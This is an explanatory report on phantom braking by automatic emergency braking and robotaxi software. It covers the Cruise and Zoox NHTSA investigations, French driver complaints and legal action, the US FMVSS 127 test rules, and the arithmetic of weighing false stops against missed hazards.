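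Replays also can't show how traffic would react when the new software brakes, and office computers may not reproduce a fault in the car's own hardware, such as the one behind Tesla's recall of October 2021. Developers can catch more of these problems by running the new software in customers' cars, where it processes live sensor data but does not control anything. If 20,000 cars each drive 50 kilometres a day, together they cover a million kilometres, enough for about 100 false stops at the old rate.

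Engineers running a silent test still need a way to tell which decisions were right. If the new software would have braked hard and the driver carried on without trouble, braking would probably have been a mistake. If the driver braked hard and the software reported nothing, it may have missed a hazard. Drivers sometimes overlook hazards and sometimes brake for other reasons, so people have to review at least a sample of the recordings.

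The whole driving system needs testing, not just the detector. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies how a new perception model can disrupt the driving software that relies on its output. For example, a planner tuned to one detector's scores might brake harder if a new detector gave the same objects higher scores. Developers can retrain the driving software from scratch, fine-tune it, or add a small layer that converts the new model's output into the form the existing software was built to use. The paper compares these options by how well the car drives afterwards.

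Before release, the developers need separate limits for false stops and for missed hazards. In the example with a million frames, the update would pass a rule that total errors must not rise, because they fall from 20,000 to 15,000, but it would fail a separate limit on false positives, which rise from 8,000 to 11,000. The limits depend on how the developers weigh the harm of a false stop against that of a missed pedestrian. Bui and colleagues also propose a check on objects outside the detector's list, which takes only one extra run of the model.

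Rules can also be too strict. Every update in the table from Yan and colleagues produced some negative flips, so a ban on new errors would have blocked all of them, including those that cut the error rate by several points. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) examines the trade-off between releasing bad models and rejecting good ones. With 1,000 flawed candidates for every 10 good ones, a company that wants 99 percent of its releases to be good can let through only about one flawed candidate in 9,900, even if every good one passes. Adding tests helps less if they tend to fail together. For instance, engineers may learn little more from ten clips of the same junction at night than from one.

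### No public case from the road

No developer is publicly known to have traced phantom braking to retraining after near misses. Each way that retraining could lead to false positives has support from mathematics, experiments or both, but none has been confirmed as a cause of phantom braking in production cars.

NHTSA's 2026 document closing its Tesla investigation does not mention retraining, and Koopman, in a press report copied in the AI Incident Database, blamed the decision threshold instead. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, written while the investigation was still open, says the cause of phantom braking is a mystery and that it affects cars from many manufacturers. The closest documented case may be the Berlin roadwork detector, whose developers traced its false positives to too few background images and warned that such errors could cause inappropriate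 braking. But it was a research system for locating roadworks, and the developers do not report that it made a car brake.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that retraining is harmless, because outsiders cannot run the test. A developer would have to train the model with and without the near-miss clips, keep everything else the same, and compare the two versions on the same ordinary drives. It would also have to train each version several times, since training the same network twice can produce thousands of negative flips by chance. Only the developer has the clips, the training software and the recordings, and it has little reason to publish a result that links its safety fix to a new defect.

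## Hard stops in traffic at Cruise and Zoox and on French motorways

A false stop is most dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. None of the Tesla reports to NHTSA described a crash, but hard braking by robotaxis has contributed to collisions that injured people, and drivers in France blame automatic braking for stops at motorway speed. Whether the driver behind can avoid a crash depends mainly on how much speed the car in front loses and how quickly they react.

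### The gap behind a braking car

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, and the follower copies the leader's braking after a reaction time of t seconds. The follower is always driving at the speed the leader had t seconds earlier, so until both have finished slowing, it is the faster of the two. The gap between them shrinks by

distance lost = Δv × t

where Δv is the leader's loss of speed. The result is the same for gentle and hard braking, as long as both cars brake equally hard.

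If two cars are travelling 30 metres apart at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), and the rear car takes 1.5 seconds to react, a slowdown of 6.7 m/s (15 mph) by the front car shortens the gap by 10 metres, to 20. A full stop would require a gap of at least 45 metres, so the cars would collide.

| Leader's loss of speed | Gap used, 1-second reaction | 1.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 4 m | 7 m | 11 m |
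| 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 7 m | 10 m | 17 m |
| 20 mph (8.9 m/s) | 9 m | 13 m | 22 m |
| Full stop from 30 m/s | 30 m | 45 m | 75 m |

The first three rows cover the slowdowns that Tesla owners typically reported. Even a distracted driver 30 metres behind would not hit a car that lost 20 mph, as long as the driver then braked as hard as the car ahead had.

Harder braking does not change the distance needed, but it makes the collision more violent. If both cars in the 30-metre example brake at 7 m/s², the gap has shrunk to 22 metres by the time the follower starts to brake, and the follower is then moving 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) faster than the car in front. This difference stays the same while both cars brake, so they collide at that relative speed about two seconds later.

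If both cars brake equally hard to a full stop, the gap between them shrinks by their initial speed multiplied by the following driver's reaction time. The follower therefore needs a headway at least as long as the reaction time, whatever the speed. Two seconds is enough for a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes as hard as the car in front. But if both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the leader brakes at 7 m/s² while the follower brakes at only 5 m/s², the follower needs 26 metres on top of the 45 covered while reacting, or 71 in total. A two-second headway at that speed is 60 metres, so the follower can still hit the car in front.

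Caradisiac's *« Freinages fantômes »* gives the legal minimum gap between vehicles on fast roads in France as two seconds. It advises motorcyclists to leave much more and to ride slightly to one side of the car ahead so that they can swerve past it.

Simulated highway runs in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* suggest how often false braking could use up this margin. Headway fell below 1.2 seconds after more than a third of the false stops, which amounted to about one in six of all runs with an inserted phantom. The car braked harder than 6.5 m/s² at its peak in 29.4 percent of the false stops, while under normal conditions the figure was 4.8 percent.

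Most of the phantoms that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. If a car braked at 6.5 m/s² for that long, it would lose 2 m/s, and the gap to a following driver with a 1.5-second reaction time would shrink by 3 metres. The danger is much greater if the car keeps braking after the phantom has disappeared. According to the study, emergency-braking controllers make irreversible decisions once they detect a hazard. A very brief error could therefore lead to a long stop.

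When the researchers required a detection to last three frames, false emergency braking fell by 63.7 percent. They inserted the phantoms to imitate attacks on lidar, so these percentages do not indicate how often ordinary cars brake for nothing. The study also does not count rear-end collisions after false braking, and the evidence that they happen comes from real traffic.

### Cruise's 7,632 hard-braking events

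NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, on 12 December 2022. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the agency had received reports of three rear-end crashes with two injuries. In all three, a Cruise car with a safety driver at the wheel had braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind.

NHTSA collected data on 7,632 occasions when Cruise's software had braked hard. Its *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), which closed the case on 20 August 2024, concludes that Cruise vehicles contributed to ten crashes. Four of these involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and caused all four reported injuries. NHTSA found no crashes or injuries in the cases it reviewed of cars becoming stuck in the road.

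Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760. NHTSA counted events by measures such as deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so the total includes justified stops and the rate is not the risk that a false stop will cause a crash. If only a tenth of the events had been needless, and all ten crashes had followed needless braking, that risk would have been one in 76. NHTSA did not publish the number of needless stops or the miles driven.

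Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three causes of unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind:

- The software wrongly predicted where the road user behind would go next.
- The sensors became less precise because the road user was so close.
- The software reacted mistakenly to a perceived risk ahead that had nothing to do with the road user behind.

The report does not explain why a wrong prediction about someone behind the car would make it brake. The software may have predicted that a fast cyclist would pass and cut in front, and slowed the car to make room. If the cyclist stayed behind, braking would make a collision more likely.

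Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related to the defect, two fewer than NHTSA's total. It disagreed with the agency's conclusion but filed the recall to settle the case. In February 2024, it had shown NHTSA data that, by its account, showed its cars braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers.

Even if that comparison is right, a robotaxi's unexpected stop could be more dangerous than a human's hard braking. Drivers can often see the deer or queue of traffic that a person ahead is braking for, and may start braking early. Their first warning of a stop caused by a wrong prediction is usually the car's brake lights. Cruise's recall report gives neither the rates nor the names of the human-driver datasets, so outsiders cannot check how similar the driving was.

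The recall covered all 1,194 cars in Cruise's US fleet, but the company had already installed the remedy. It had updated the software throughout 2023 and during its pause in operations from 26 October 2023 to 13 May 2024. The updates changed how the cars perceived their surroundings, predicted movement and planned their response. NHTSA accepted that Cruise's data showed fewer hard-braking incidents afterwards, but published no figures. As with Tesla's updates, the public has no count of missed detections before and after the change.

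### Two motorcycle crashes at Zoox

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had two similar crashes within five days in April 2024. Both involved Toyota Highlander test vehicles driving themselves with a safety driver aboard. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) records that both happened in daylight and caused minor injuries.

In Las Vegas on 24 April, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the Zoox vehicle braked for a cyclist beside it. Zoox later acknowledged that the vehicle had braked harder than necessary. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), this error can occur when a traffic light has just turned green and a cyclist is in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

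In San Francisco on 28 April, the vehicle had just entered a junction on a green light and was bearing right when a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind it and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the report Zoox had to file, gives a speed of 7 mph.

When a car stops from 7 mph, a follower travelling at the same speed who reacts in 1.5 seconds closes the gap by less than 5 metres. A motorcyclist who is catching up needs much more room. If the rider was doing 20 mph, an invented figure, and could brake at 7 m/s², the rider would have needed about 11 metres to avoid the Highlander without changing lanes if the car had kept moving at 7 mph, and about 18 metres if it stopped. The rider's speed would have created much of the danger, but the stop would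 have added 7 metres to the distance needed.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes two further collisions partly to the software's hard braking, without describing them. The totals from the two investigations are small, but they show a clear pattern:

| | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | 12 December 2022 | 10 May 2024 |
| Investigation closed | 20 August 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
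| Vehicles covered | 1,194 | 258 |
| Crashes to which the vehicles contributed | 10 | 4 |
| Crashes involving a vulnerable road user | 4 | 4 |
| Crashes causing injury | 4 | 3 |

Seven of the eight crashes involving vulnerable road users caused an injury, while none of the other six did. A car's bumper and crumple zone can absorb a low-speed collision that would throw a rider off a motorcycle. Readers can therefore miss much of the harm if crash totals don't identify who was involved.

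Zoox imposed temporary restrictions the day after each April crash, though it has not said what they were. It updated the software in its test vehicles on 30 July 2024 and in its driverless robotaxis on 7 November. The company told NHTSA that neither error had happened again after 28 April or had ever happened in the driverless vehicles. It argued that the errors were not safety defects, because such situations were rare and the consequences mild, but it filed a recall in March 2025 after NHTSA disagreed.

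The absence of repeats is weak evidence that the update worked. The temporary restrictions stayed in place for the first three months on the test vehicles, and longer on the robotaxis. If these situations were as rare as Zoox said, a small fleet might have gone months without encountering one even with the old software.

### Overreacting to a real road user

In both April crashes, the Zoox software braked for a real person but overestimated the danger. Neither situation warranted such a hard stop, so this is still phantom braking, but it needs different remedies from braking for a shadow or a reflection.

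In Las Vegas, the car needed a better prediction of what the cyclist would do, or a milder response while that prediction was uncertain. Neither checking a second sensor nor a persistence check would have helped, because lidar and radar would both have confirmed the cyclist, who remained in view.

Such braking is also harder to judge than braking for a shadow, which no driver needs to do. A cyclist at the edge of a crosswalk might ride out when the car's light turns green, so preparing to stop would be right, and the only mistake might be braking too hard.

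Under the following-driver formula, milder braking leaves the driver behind more room. Suppose the car brakes for one second, until it is clear that the cyclist is staying put. At 7 m/s², it slows by 7 m/s, and a follower with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds loses 10.5 metres of gap. At 2 m/s², the follower loses only 3 metres. But the car will be going faster if the cyclist does ride out. A car that also measures the gap behind it could brake more gently when somebody is close, provided it still has room to stop for the person ahead.

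The third cause in Cruise's list, a mistaken reaction to a perceived risk ahead, could include braking for nothing. Cruise does not say how many of its eight collisions it attributes to that cause, or what the software had classified as a risk. The two investigations show that needless hard braking can injure people, but they provide little evidence about how often shadows or pictures cause it.

### Sudden stops reported in France

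The French reports concern ordinary cars with human drivers. The best known comes from Joanna Peyrache, who was driving a Peugeot 208 on the A40 motorway in April 2025. In The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*, she describes a clear day with no cars ahead or alongside. Her car braked violently from 120 km/h to a standstill, and the vehicle behind hit it. Several people were hurt, none seriously.

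Peyrache recalled that the car lost its speed over three seconds. Stopping from 120 km/h in that time would require 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can normally achieve. At 7 m/s², the stop would take 4.8 seconds and 79 metres. A driver in a violent stop could easily misjudge the time by a second or two, so the discrepancy does not undermine the rest of her account. Other versions are more extreme. Daubié's written question to the French government in July 2025, *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*, gives the initial speed as 130 km/h. Caradisiac describes cars stopping from 130 km/h in a few tenths of a second, which is physically impossible, since the stop would take four seconds even at 9 m/s².

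If Peyrache's car stopped completely from 120 km/h, a driver behind who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked equally hard would have needed a gap of 50 metres to avoid hitting it. The published accounts do not give the actual gap.

After her story appeared, Peyrache asked other drivers to contact her and received more than 600 responses, many of which she had not yet read. A Facebook group had about 2,800 members by the summer of 2026, according to Virgilio's *La frenata fantasma si espande a macchia d'olio*. Like the Tesla complaints that followed the recall and The Washington Post's article, these numbers reflect publicity as well as braking. They also don't count confirmed events, since people can join a group without having had an incident.

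The responses describe several kinds of event. Demotivateur's *Les “freinages fantômes” touchent des milliers d'automobilistes* quotes one driver whose car had twice braked by itself on a roundabout, and another whose car braked for a nonexistent vehicle on the motorway while in an automatic driving mode, probably adaptive cruise control. Pierre Chasseray, head of the motorists' association 40 millions d'automobilistes, said his own car had braked sharply from 130 to 110 km/h for no reason. That slowdown would shorten the gap to a following car by about 8 metres, compared with 54 for a full stop from the same speed. Counting all these events as AEB failures would hide the differences in their causes and in how dangerous they are.

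### The French inquiry and legal action

The transport ministry gave the inquiry to its vehicle and engine market surveillance service (SSMVM in French), which must question manufacturers, test cars on the road and determine whether the faults are systematic or isolated. According to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*, the technical work began in August 2025 and covers software faults, badly calibrated sensors and weather that disturbs sensor signals.

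The Ministère de la Transition écologique later added an online questionnaire, *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, for incidents involving vehicles registered in France. Drivers give the make, model and year of the car, the circumstances, and any checks already made, such as recalibrating the sensors. The answers could show whether reports are concentrated in particular models, but like the Tesla complaints, they cannot show how often phantom braking occurs.

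The question about calibration could be especially useful. Peyrache, a driver rather than an engineer, suspects that a new windscreen or a minor knock can upset these systems, and the geometry makes this plausible. If a knock turns a forward radar one degree to the side and the software does not correct for it, an object 100 metres ahead appears 1.7 metres from its true position. That is about half the width of a motorway lane, enough to place a vehicle from the next lane partly in the car's path. Calibration would be a likely cause if many of the reported cars had recently had a windscreen replaced or a bumper repaired, while the inquiry would have more reason to examine the software if few had.

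On 29 June 2026, eleven drivers began legal action at the court in Aix-en-Provence. *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that the drivers say cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) stopped suddenly and without warning. The cars in the case file include the Volkswagen Tiguan, Dacia Bigster, Peugeot 308, Citroën C4, Skoda Kodiaq and Ford Focus. Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (2026) describes the case as both a complaint and a group action.

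Virgilio thinks this variety may point to a fault in components or software that several manufacturers share. That is possible, since many carmakers buy sensors from the same suppliers. But different systems can also make the same kind of mistake independently, as the detectors fooled by the painted car did. News coverage would prompt owners of every make to file reports, whatever the cause. To test for a shared fault, the inquiry would have to compare the suppliers and software versions in the reported cars with those in similar cars without reports.

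Stellantis, which makes Peugeot and Citroën cars, told The Connexion that emergency braking activates when a driver fails to notice an obstacle or hazard, and that it "is designed, approved, and functions solely for that purpose". The statement does not address what Peyrache's car detected. Daubié writes that manufacturers usually describe the incidents as normal operation or isolated cases. But The Connexion reports that manufacturers accept that false positives occur, when systems mistake debris, reflections or overhead gantries for obstacles.

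The inquiry does not appear to have published any findings. On 1 September 2026, Breizh-Info's *Freinages fantômes* (2026) reported that a drivers' association, the Ligue de Défense des Conducteurs, had criticised the government's slow response to the growing number of reports. Many drivers have reported unexplained braking, and at least one reported stop ended in a crash with injuries, but the public evidence has not yet shown that AEB caused that stop or that the different makes share a fault.

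### Who is to blame for a rear-end crash

Insurers and police usually hold the following driver responsible for a rear-end crash, because drivers are supposed to leave enough room to stop. In Peyrache's case, the other driver's insurer had to pay. The police asked for a technical examination of her car, but the prosecutor's office declined. Peyrache believes it declined because nobody had died.

The usual rule of blaming the following driver is reasonable, since a driver one second behind would probably also have hit a car that stopped for a real obstacle. But a crash can have two causes, and settling the claim against the following driver removes the main reason to look for the other one, so crash statistics can miss false stops. The statistics can also exaggerate false stops, because a high number of rear-end crashes, like that of Uber's test cars, does not prove needless braking.

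A driver who suspects a false stop also has difficulty proving it. A typical crash recorder stores a few seconds of data such as speed and accelerator and brake pedal positions. If the car slowed at 8 m/s² while the driver's foot was off the brake, the recording would suggest that the car had braked by itself, but it would not show whether something was in the road. An investigator would need the camera images or the software's list of detected objects to determine that, and the car may not have saved either.

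Even when the data exists, French drivers cannot easily get it. Daubié writes that manufacturers usually lock it behind their own diagnostic tools, so owners, independent garages and insurers cannot read it. To prove a defect, the owner needs an independent technical report. Manufacturers rarely agree to an examination out of court, so the owner usually has to ask a court to order one.

The Connexion mentions another French case in which a car braked suddenly on a motorway, a passenger was killed, and the driver was later convicted of involuntary manslaughter. The newspaper does not report whether the court examined the car's data or considered a false AEB activation, so the case does not show that phantom braking has killed anyone. However, a driver could face a similar conviction if the car braked by itself and nobody could prove it.

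Cruise and Zoox owned their vehicles, kept detailed recordings and had to report their crashes to NHTSA. Cruise gave the agency documents and videos over eleven months, and Zoox could identify the cyclist its vehicle had braked for. The robotaxi investigations therefore found specific causes from only 14 crashes, while hundreds of French reports have not yet led to one. The court in Aix-en-Provence could order the technical examination that the prosecutor refused Peyrache, but by then a car may have overwritten its data or been scrapped.

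## Choosing between false stops and missed pedestrians in the US braking rule

US regulators have tried to limit both false stops and missed hazards before a car goes on sale. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks and sets track tests for both errors. The tests include 20 combinations of conditions in which a car must avoid a vehicle or pedestrian, but only two scenes in which it must not brake.

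### What the car must avoid

According to the eCFR, AEB must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h (about 6 to 90 mph) when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h (45 mph) for a pedestrian. The track tests cover a narrower range. In each test, the car must warn the driver and then avoid touching the target.

| Target | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
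| Stopped vehicle | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | day |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | day |
| Vehicle braking at 0.3–0.5 g, 12–40 metres ahead | 50 or 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking | day |
| Adult walking across from the right | 10–60 km/h | day and night |
| Adult crossing from the left at a jogging pace | 10–60 km/h | day |
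| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h | day and night |
| Adult walking along the lane, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | day and night |

NHTSA can choose any speed in these ranges, and a car that touches the target once fails. Carmakers asked for a more lenient rule, such as avoiding contact in five runs out of seven, but NHTSA refused. If a car avoids contact in 95 percent of runs in each of the 20 combinations, its chance of passing one run of each is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of passing them all, it must succeed in about 99.7 percent of runs. Engineers can reach that figure by improving the detector or by making the car brake earlier and on weaker evidence, but the second approach produces more false stops.

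The test with the child dummy leaves little time for checking. The dummy moves at 5 km/h and takes about 1.6 seconds to get from the parked cars to the middle of the tested car's path. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 22 metres. It needs 14 metres to stop at 7 m/s², which leaves 8 metres, or 0.6 seconds, for the software to recognise the child and for the brakes to take effect. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, simulated one version of this test and found that the car must respond within 0.35 seconds. A system running at ten frames a second gets only three frames in that time, so a car with a five-frame persistence check would hit the dummy.

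### Two scenes in which the car must not brake

In the first false-activation test, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel trench plate. In the second, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. Testers run both tests with and without pressing the brake pedal. The car passes if its automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any deceleration from the driver's braking.

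A car can therefore slow noticeably for no reason and still pass. The mildest of the typical Tesla slowdowns, at 1.5 m/s², would be within the limit, but losing 20 mph over three seconds would exceed it.

The plate mainly tests the radar, and the gap between parked cars tests path prediction. NHTSA chose these scenes because it believed cars would meet them most often and because they were known to be difficult for existing systems, but it acknowledged that they were not comprehensive. Neither scene contains an oncoming truck, a picture of a person or a plastic bag. The general test conditions also exclude bridges and overhead signs, debris on the track, and driving towards a low sun. These exclusions make the results easier to repeat, but they remove several situations in which owners have reported phantom braking.

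UN Regulation 152, the international regulation for AEB in passenger cars, puts a more general duty on carmakers. They must design the system to avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent and demonstrate this to the authority that approves the car. The duty covers shadows and bridges as well as steel plates, but neither the UN regulation nor the US standard sets a maximum rate of false stops.

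European rules on missed detections have recently become stricter. The Hungarian news site Infostart reports that the European Union has required AEB in new passenger cars since 7 July 2024 and that, since July 2026, the systems must also detect pedestrians and cyclists. The US tests do not include cyclists.

### The carmakers' objection

In 2024, the Alliance, Toyota and Volkswagen petitioned NHTSA to reconsider its ban on contact in the tests. They argued that the ban would cause more false positives and more rear-end crashes.

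Toyota's main argument concerned speed. A car that needs t seconds to apply its brakes and then slows at a must start the process at a time to collision of

t + v / 2a

where v is its speed towards a stopped vehicle. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², that is 1.1 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.9 seconds at 80 km/h. The faster car has to predict a collision 0.8 seconds further ahead, when its own driver might still steer around the obstacle or the vehicle in front might turn off. Toyota wrote that engineers can design a system to allow for bends and parked cars, but not to know what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may stop or change direction to avoid the car.

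Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at low speed, such as up to 10 km/h. This would give the software very little extra time. A car needs 0.55 metres to stop from 10 km/h at 7 m/s², and at 80 km/h it covers that distance in 0.025 seconds, much less than the time between two camera frames. The allowance would help a car that narrowly fails the tests. In NHTSA's 2023 trials, one car avoided contact in every test except three of the five with a braking lead vehicle, where it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less.

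NHTSA calculated that the allowance would cause another 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death among pedestrians each year, with an economic cost of $179.1 million. The agency also regarded hitting a person as unacceptable at any speed.

NHTSA called the carmakers' arguments about false stops speculative. The carmakers had provided no data on how many more false positives the standard would cause, and NHTSA knew of none. The agency assumed in its own analysis that false positives would stay as common as in existing cars. It added that the standard's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, so a few more rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh the benefits. If a particular model braked without cause, NHTSA could still investigate it and seek a recall.

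Neither side had the most important number, the rate of false stops per mile. Carmakers could have supplied it more easily, since they can collect recordings from their own cars, and Tesla alone had far more reports of phantom braking than NHTSA. Their case is weaker because they didn't supply it. But the mechanism they describe is sound. A detector that must act sooner has less data for telling a person from a shadow.

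The weakest part of NHTSA's reply is its stated belief that well-designed systems would not produce false positives. In the same document, the agency acknowledges that current systems do produce them, and no threshold can prevent them entirely while shadows and pedestrians receive overlapping scores.

The Alliance compared false stops to the injuries that early, high-powered airbags caused, which NHTSA eventually addressed by changing the airbag standard. NHTSA rejected the comparison, arguing that those airbags could not meet the original standard without dangerous force, whereas a false stop is an engineering failure that nobody requires. Both sides are partly right, because a carmaker can fix the cause of any particular false stop, but reducing misses with a given detector will cause more false stops in other situations.

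### A proposed delay to 2031

On 17 January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court put the case on hold in February, after the new Trump administration began its own review of the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until 1 September 2031 to comply and small manufacturers until September 2032. The current 2029 deadline for major carmakers stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the new dates come from a notice of proposed rulemaking, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests that the decision is final.

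NHTSA now doubts whether carmakers can meet the standard in time. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, and so unable to sell them. In preliminary tests, the braking systems of 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

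NHTSA had been more optimistic in 2024, citing Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share that avoided it in every run rose from 10 percent of 2023 models to 56 percent of 2024 models. The two findings are compatible, because a daytime test at 70 km/h is weak evidence of how cars respond to a pedestrian at night or a stopped car at 100 km/h.

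In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year, so a two-year delay could mean about 720 more deaths if carmakers could have complied on time. If they could not, some might have met the original deadline by lowering thresholds, and the extra time would let them improve their detectors instead.

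The proposal keeps the ban on contact but invites comments. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that NHTSA might reconsider its requirements if carmakers show that unexpected braking poses a significant risk. The Alliance still wants substantial changes. Its head, John Bozzella, said the current standard would make driving with AEB unpredictable and erratic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report.

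### When braking is the better bet

The costs of the two errors determine how sure a car should be before it brakes. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, C_false the cost of a false stop and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. If the car brakes, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it keeps going, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking costs less when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

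| Cost of a miss compared with a false stop | Brake when the probability of a hazard exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

If missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as a false stop, the car should brake for anything with more than about a 1 percent chance of being a real hazard. In cases just above that threshold, about 99 stops in 100 will be false. The share among all stops will be lower, because many real pedestrians score far above the threshold. Even a car that follows this rule perfectly will sometimes brake for shadows. Raising the threshold would prevent some of those stops, but the extra missed pedestrians would do more harm than the false stops would have.

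The formula assumes that braking prevents all the harm of a collision. If it prevents only half, C_miss falls by half, and the threshold in the example rises to about 2 percent. The formula also assumes that the car must decide now whether to brake. A car travelling at 50 km/h that detects a pale object 60 metres ahead has three seconds to find out whether it is a bag or a child, so it need not brake hard immediately for a 1 percent chance that it is a child. It should apply the threshold at the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision.

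The estimated probability that an object is a hazard must also match how often such objects are hazards on the road. If the braking threshold is 1 percent, a detector trained on data where hazards are ten times as common as on the road would brake for objects with only about a 0.1 percent chance of being hazards.

An attentive driver also raises the threshold. If the driver would avoid 90 percent of the collisions without help, a missed detection by AEB does only a tenth as much harm on average, so the ratio falls from 100 to 10 and the threshold rises to 9 percent. This supports the usual practice of tuning AEB to make few false stops and driverless cars to miss few hazards. The same detector may therefore need a lower threshold when a company removes the driver.

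### Costs in a published test

Few developers publish both error rates, so the counts in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* are useful for this calculation. On the hypothetical road with 10,000 harmless crossings for every avoidable collision, the paper's last-resort brake would activate correctly in 76% of avoidable collisions, and needlessly about 112 times for each one.

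Suppose a false stop does 1 unit of harm and a collision does 100. For each avoidable collision, the brake would prevent at most 76 units of harm and cause 112, so it would do more harm than good. It would be worth having only if a collision were more than about 147 times as harmful as a false stop. On a road with ten times as many hazards, the ratio would need to exceed only about 15.

The saving of 76 units is probably too high. The study counts a hazard as detected if the system orders the car to brake, even if the order comes too late. In the crossing trials, the order came an average of 0.35 seconds before the collision would have happened. The simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond and then needed time to build up force, so in an average case the car would hardly have slowed. The share of collisions prevented may therefore be much lower than the study's recall of 75.8 percent,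 which counts brake commands.

The developers could make the brake respond sooner by requiring fewer consecutive scans before it acts, but it would then make more needless stops. If the car's main software prevents nine in ten collisions, the last-resort brake will encounter only a tenth as many real hazards, while the number of harmless crossings will stay almost the same, so the brake will need a much lower false-positive rate to be worthwhile.

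### One false stop every 28 hours

A car that makes ten braking decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false stop, the car will make one about every 28 hours of driving. An owner who drives 400 hours a year would have about 14 false stops a year.

Real emergencies are much rarer. If a driver faces one collision that AEB could prevent in 10,000 hours of driving (an invented figure), a car with an error rate of one in a million will make 360 false stops for each justified one. If a missed collision is 100 times as harmful as a false stop, the error rate would have to be below about 0.28 in a million for the system to do more good than harm.

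This calculation treats every decision as independent, but a shadow can cause several false decisions in a row that produce only one stop. If false decisions come in groups of five, the car makes a false stop every 139 hours instead of every 28. An owner who drives 400 hours a year would still have about three false stops in that time.

Track tests cannot detect error rates this low. Each false-activation run begins about five seconds before the car reaches the plate or the parked cars, enough time for 50 decisions. Each scene is run both with and without driver braking, so the four runs total 200 decisions. A car with the one-in-a-million error rate would have only a 0.02 percent chance of a false stop during those runs, so it would almost certainly pass, even though its owner would experience a false stop every few weeks.

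Even for steel plates, a few runs provide little evidence. A car that brakes for half of all plates has a one-in-four chance of passing two runs. After two independent runs with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For longer tests, the upper limit after n independent runs with no failures is about 3 / n.

By the same rule, a company would need about 30,000 hours without a false stop to show that its cars make fewer than one every 10,000 hours. At an average speed of 50 km/h, that is 1.5 million kilometres. A fleet of 20,000 customers' cars could cover that distance in two days, but a handful of test cars would take years, and a major software update could make the result outdated.

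Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, propose splitting the assessment of a car's safety into parts that are easier to measure. In their example, a car must have fewer than one collision in 100,000 kilometres. It meets this target if there is less than one object on the road every 100 kilometres and the car misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Testers would need about 3,000 approaches to objects without a miss to support the detection figure, and they could stage these instead of waiting for objects to appear on the road.

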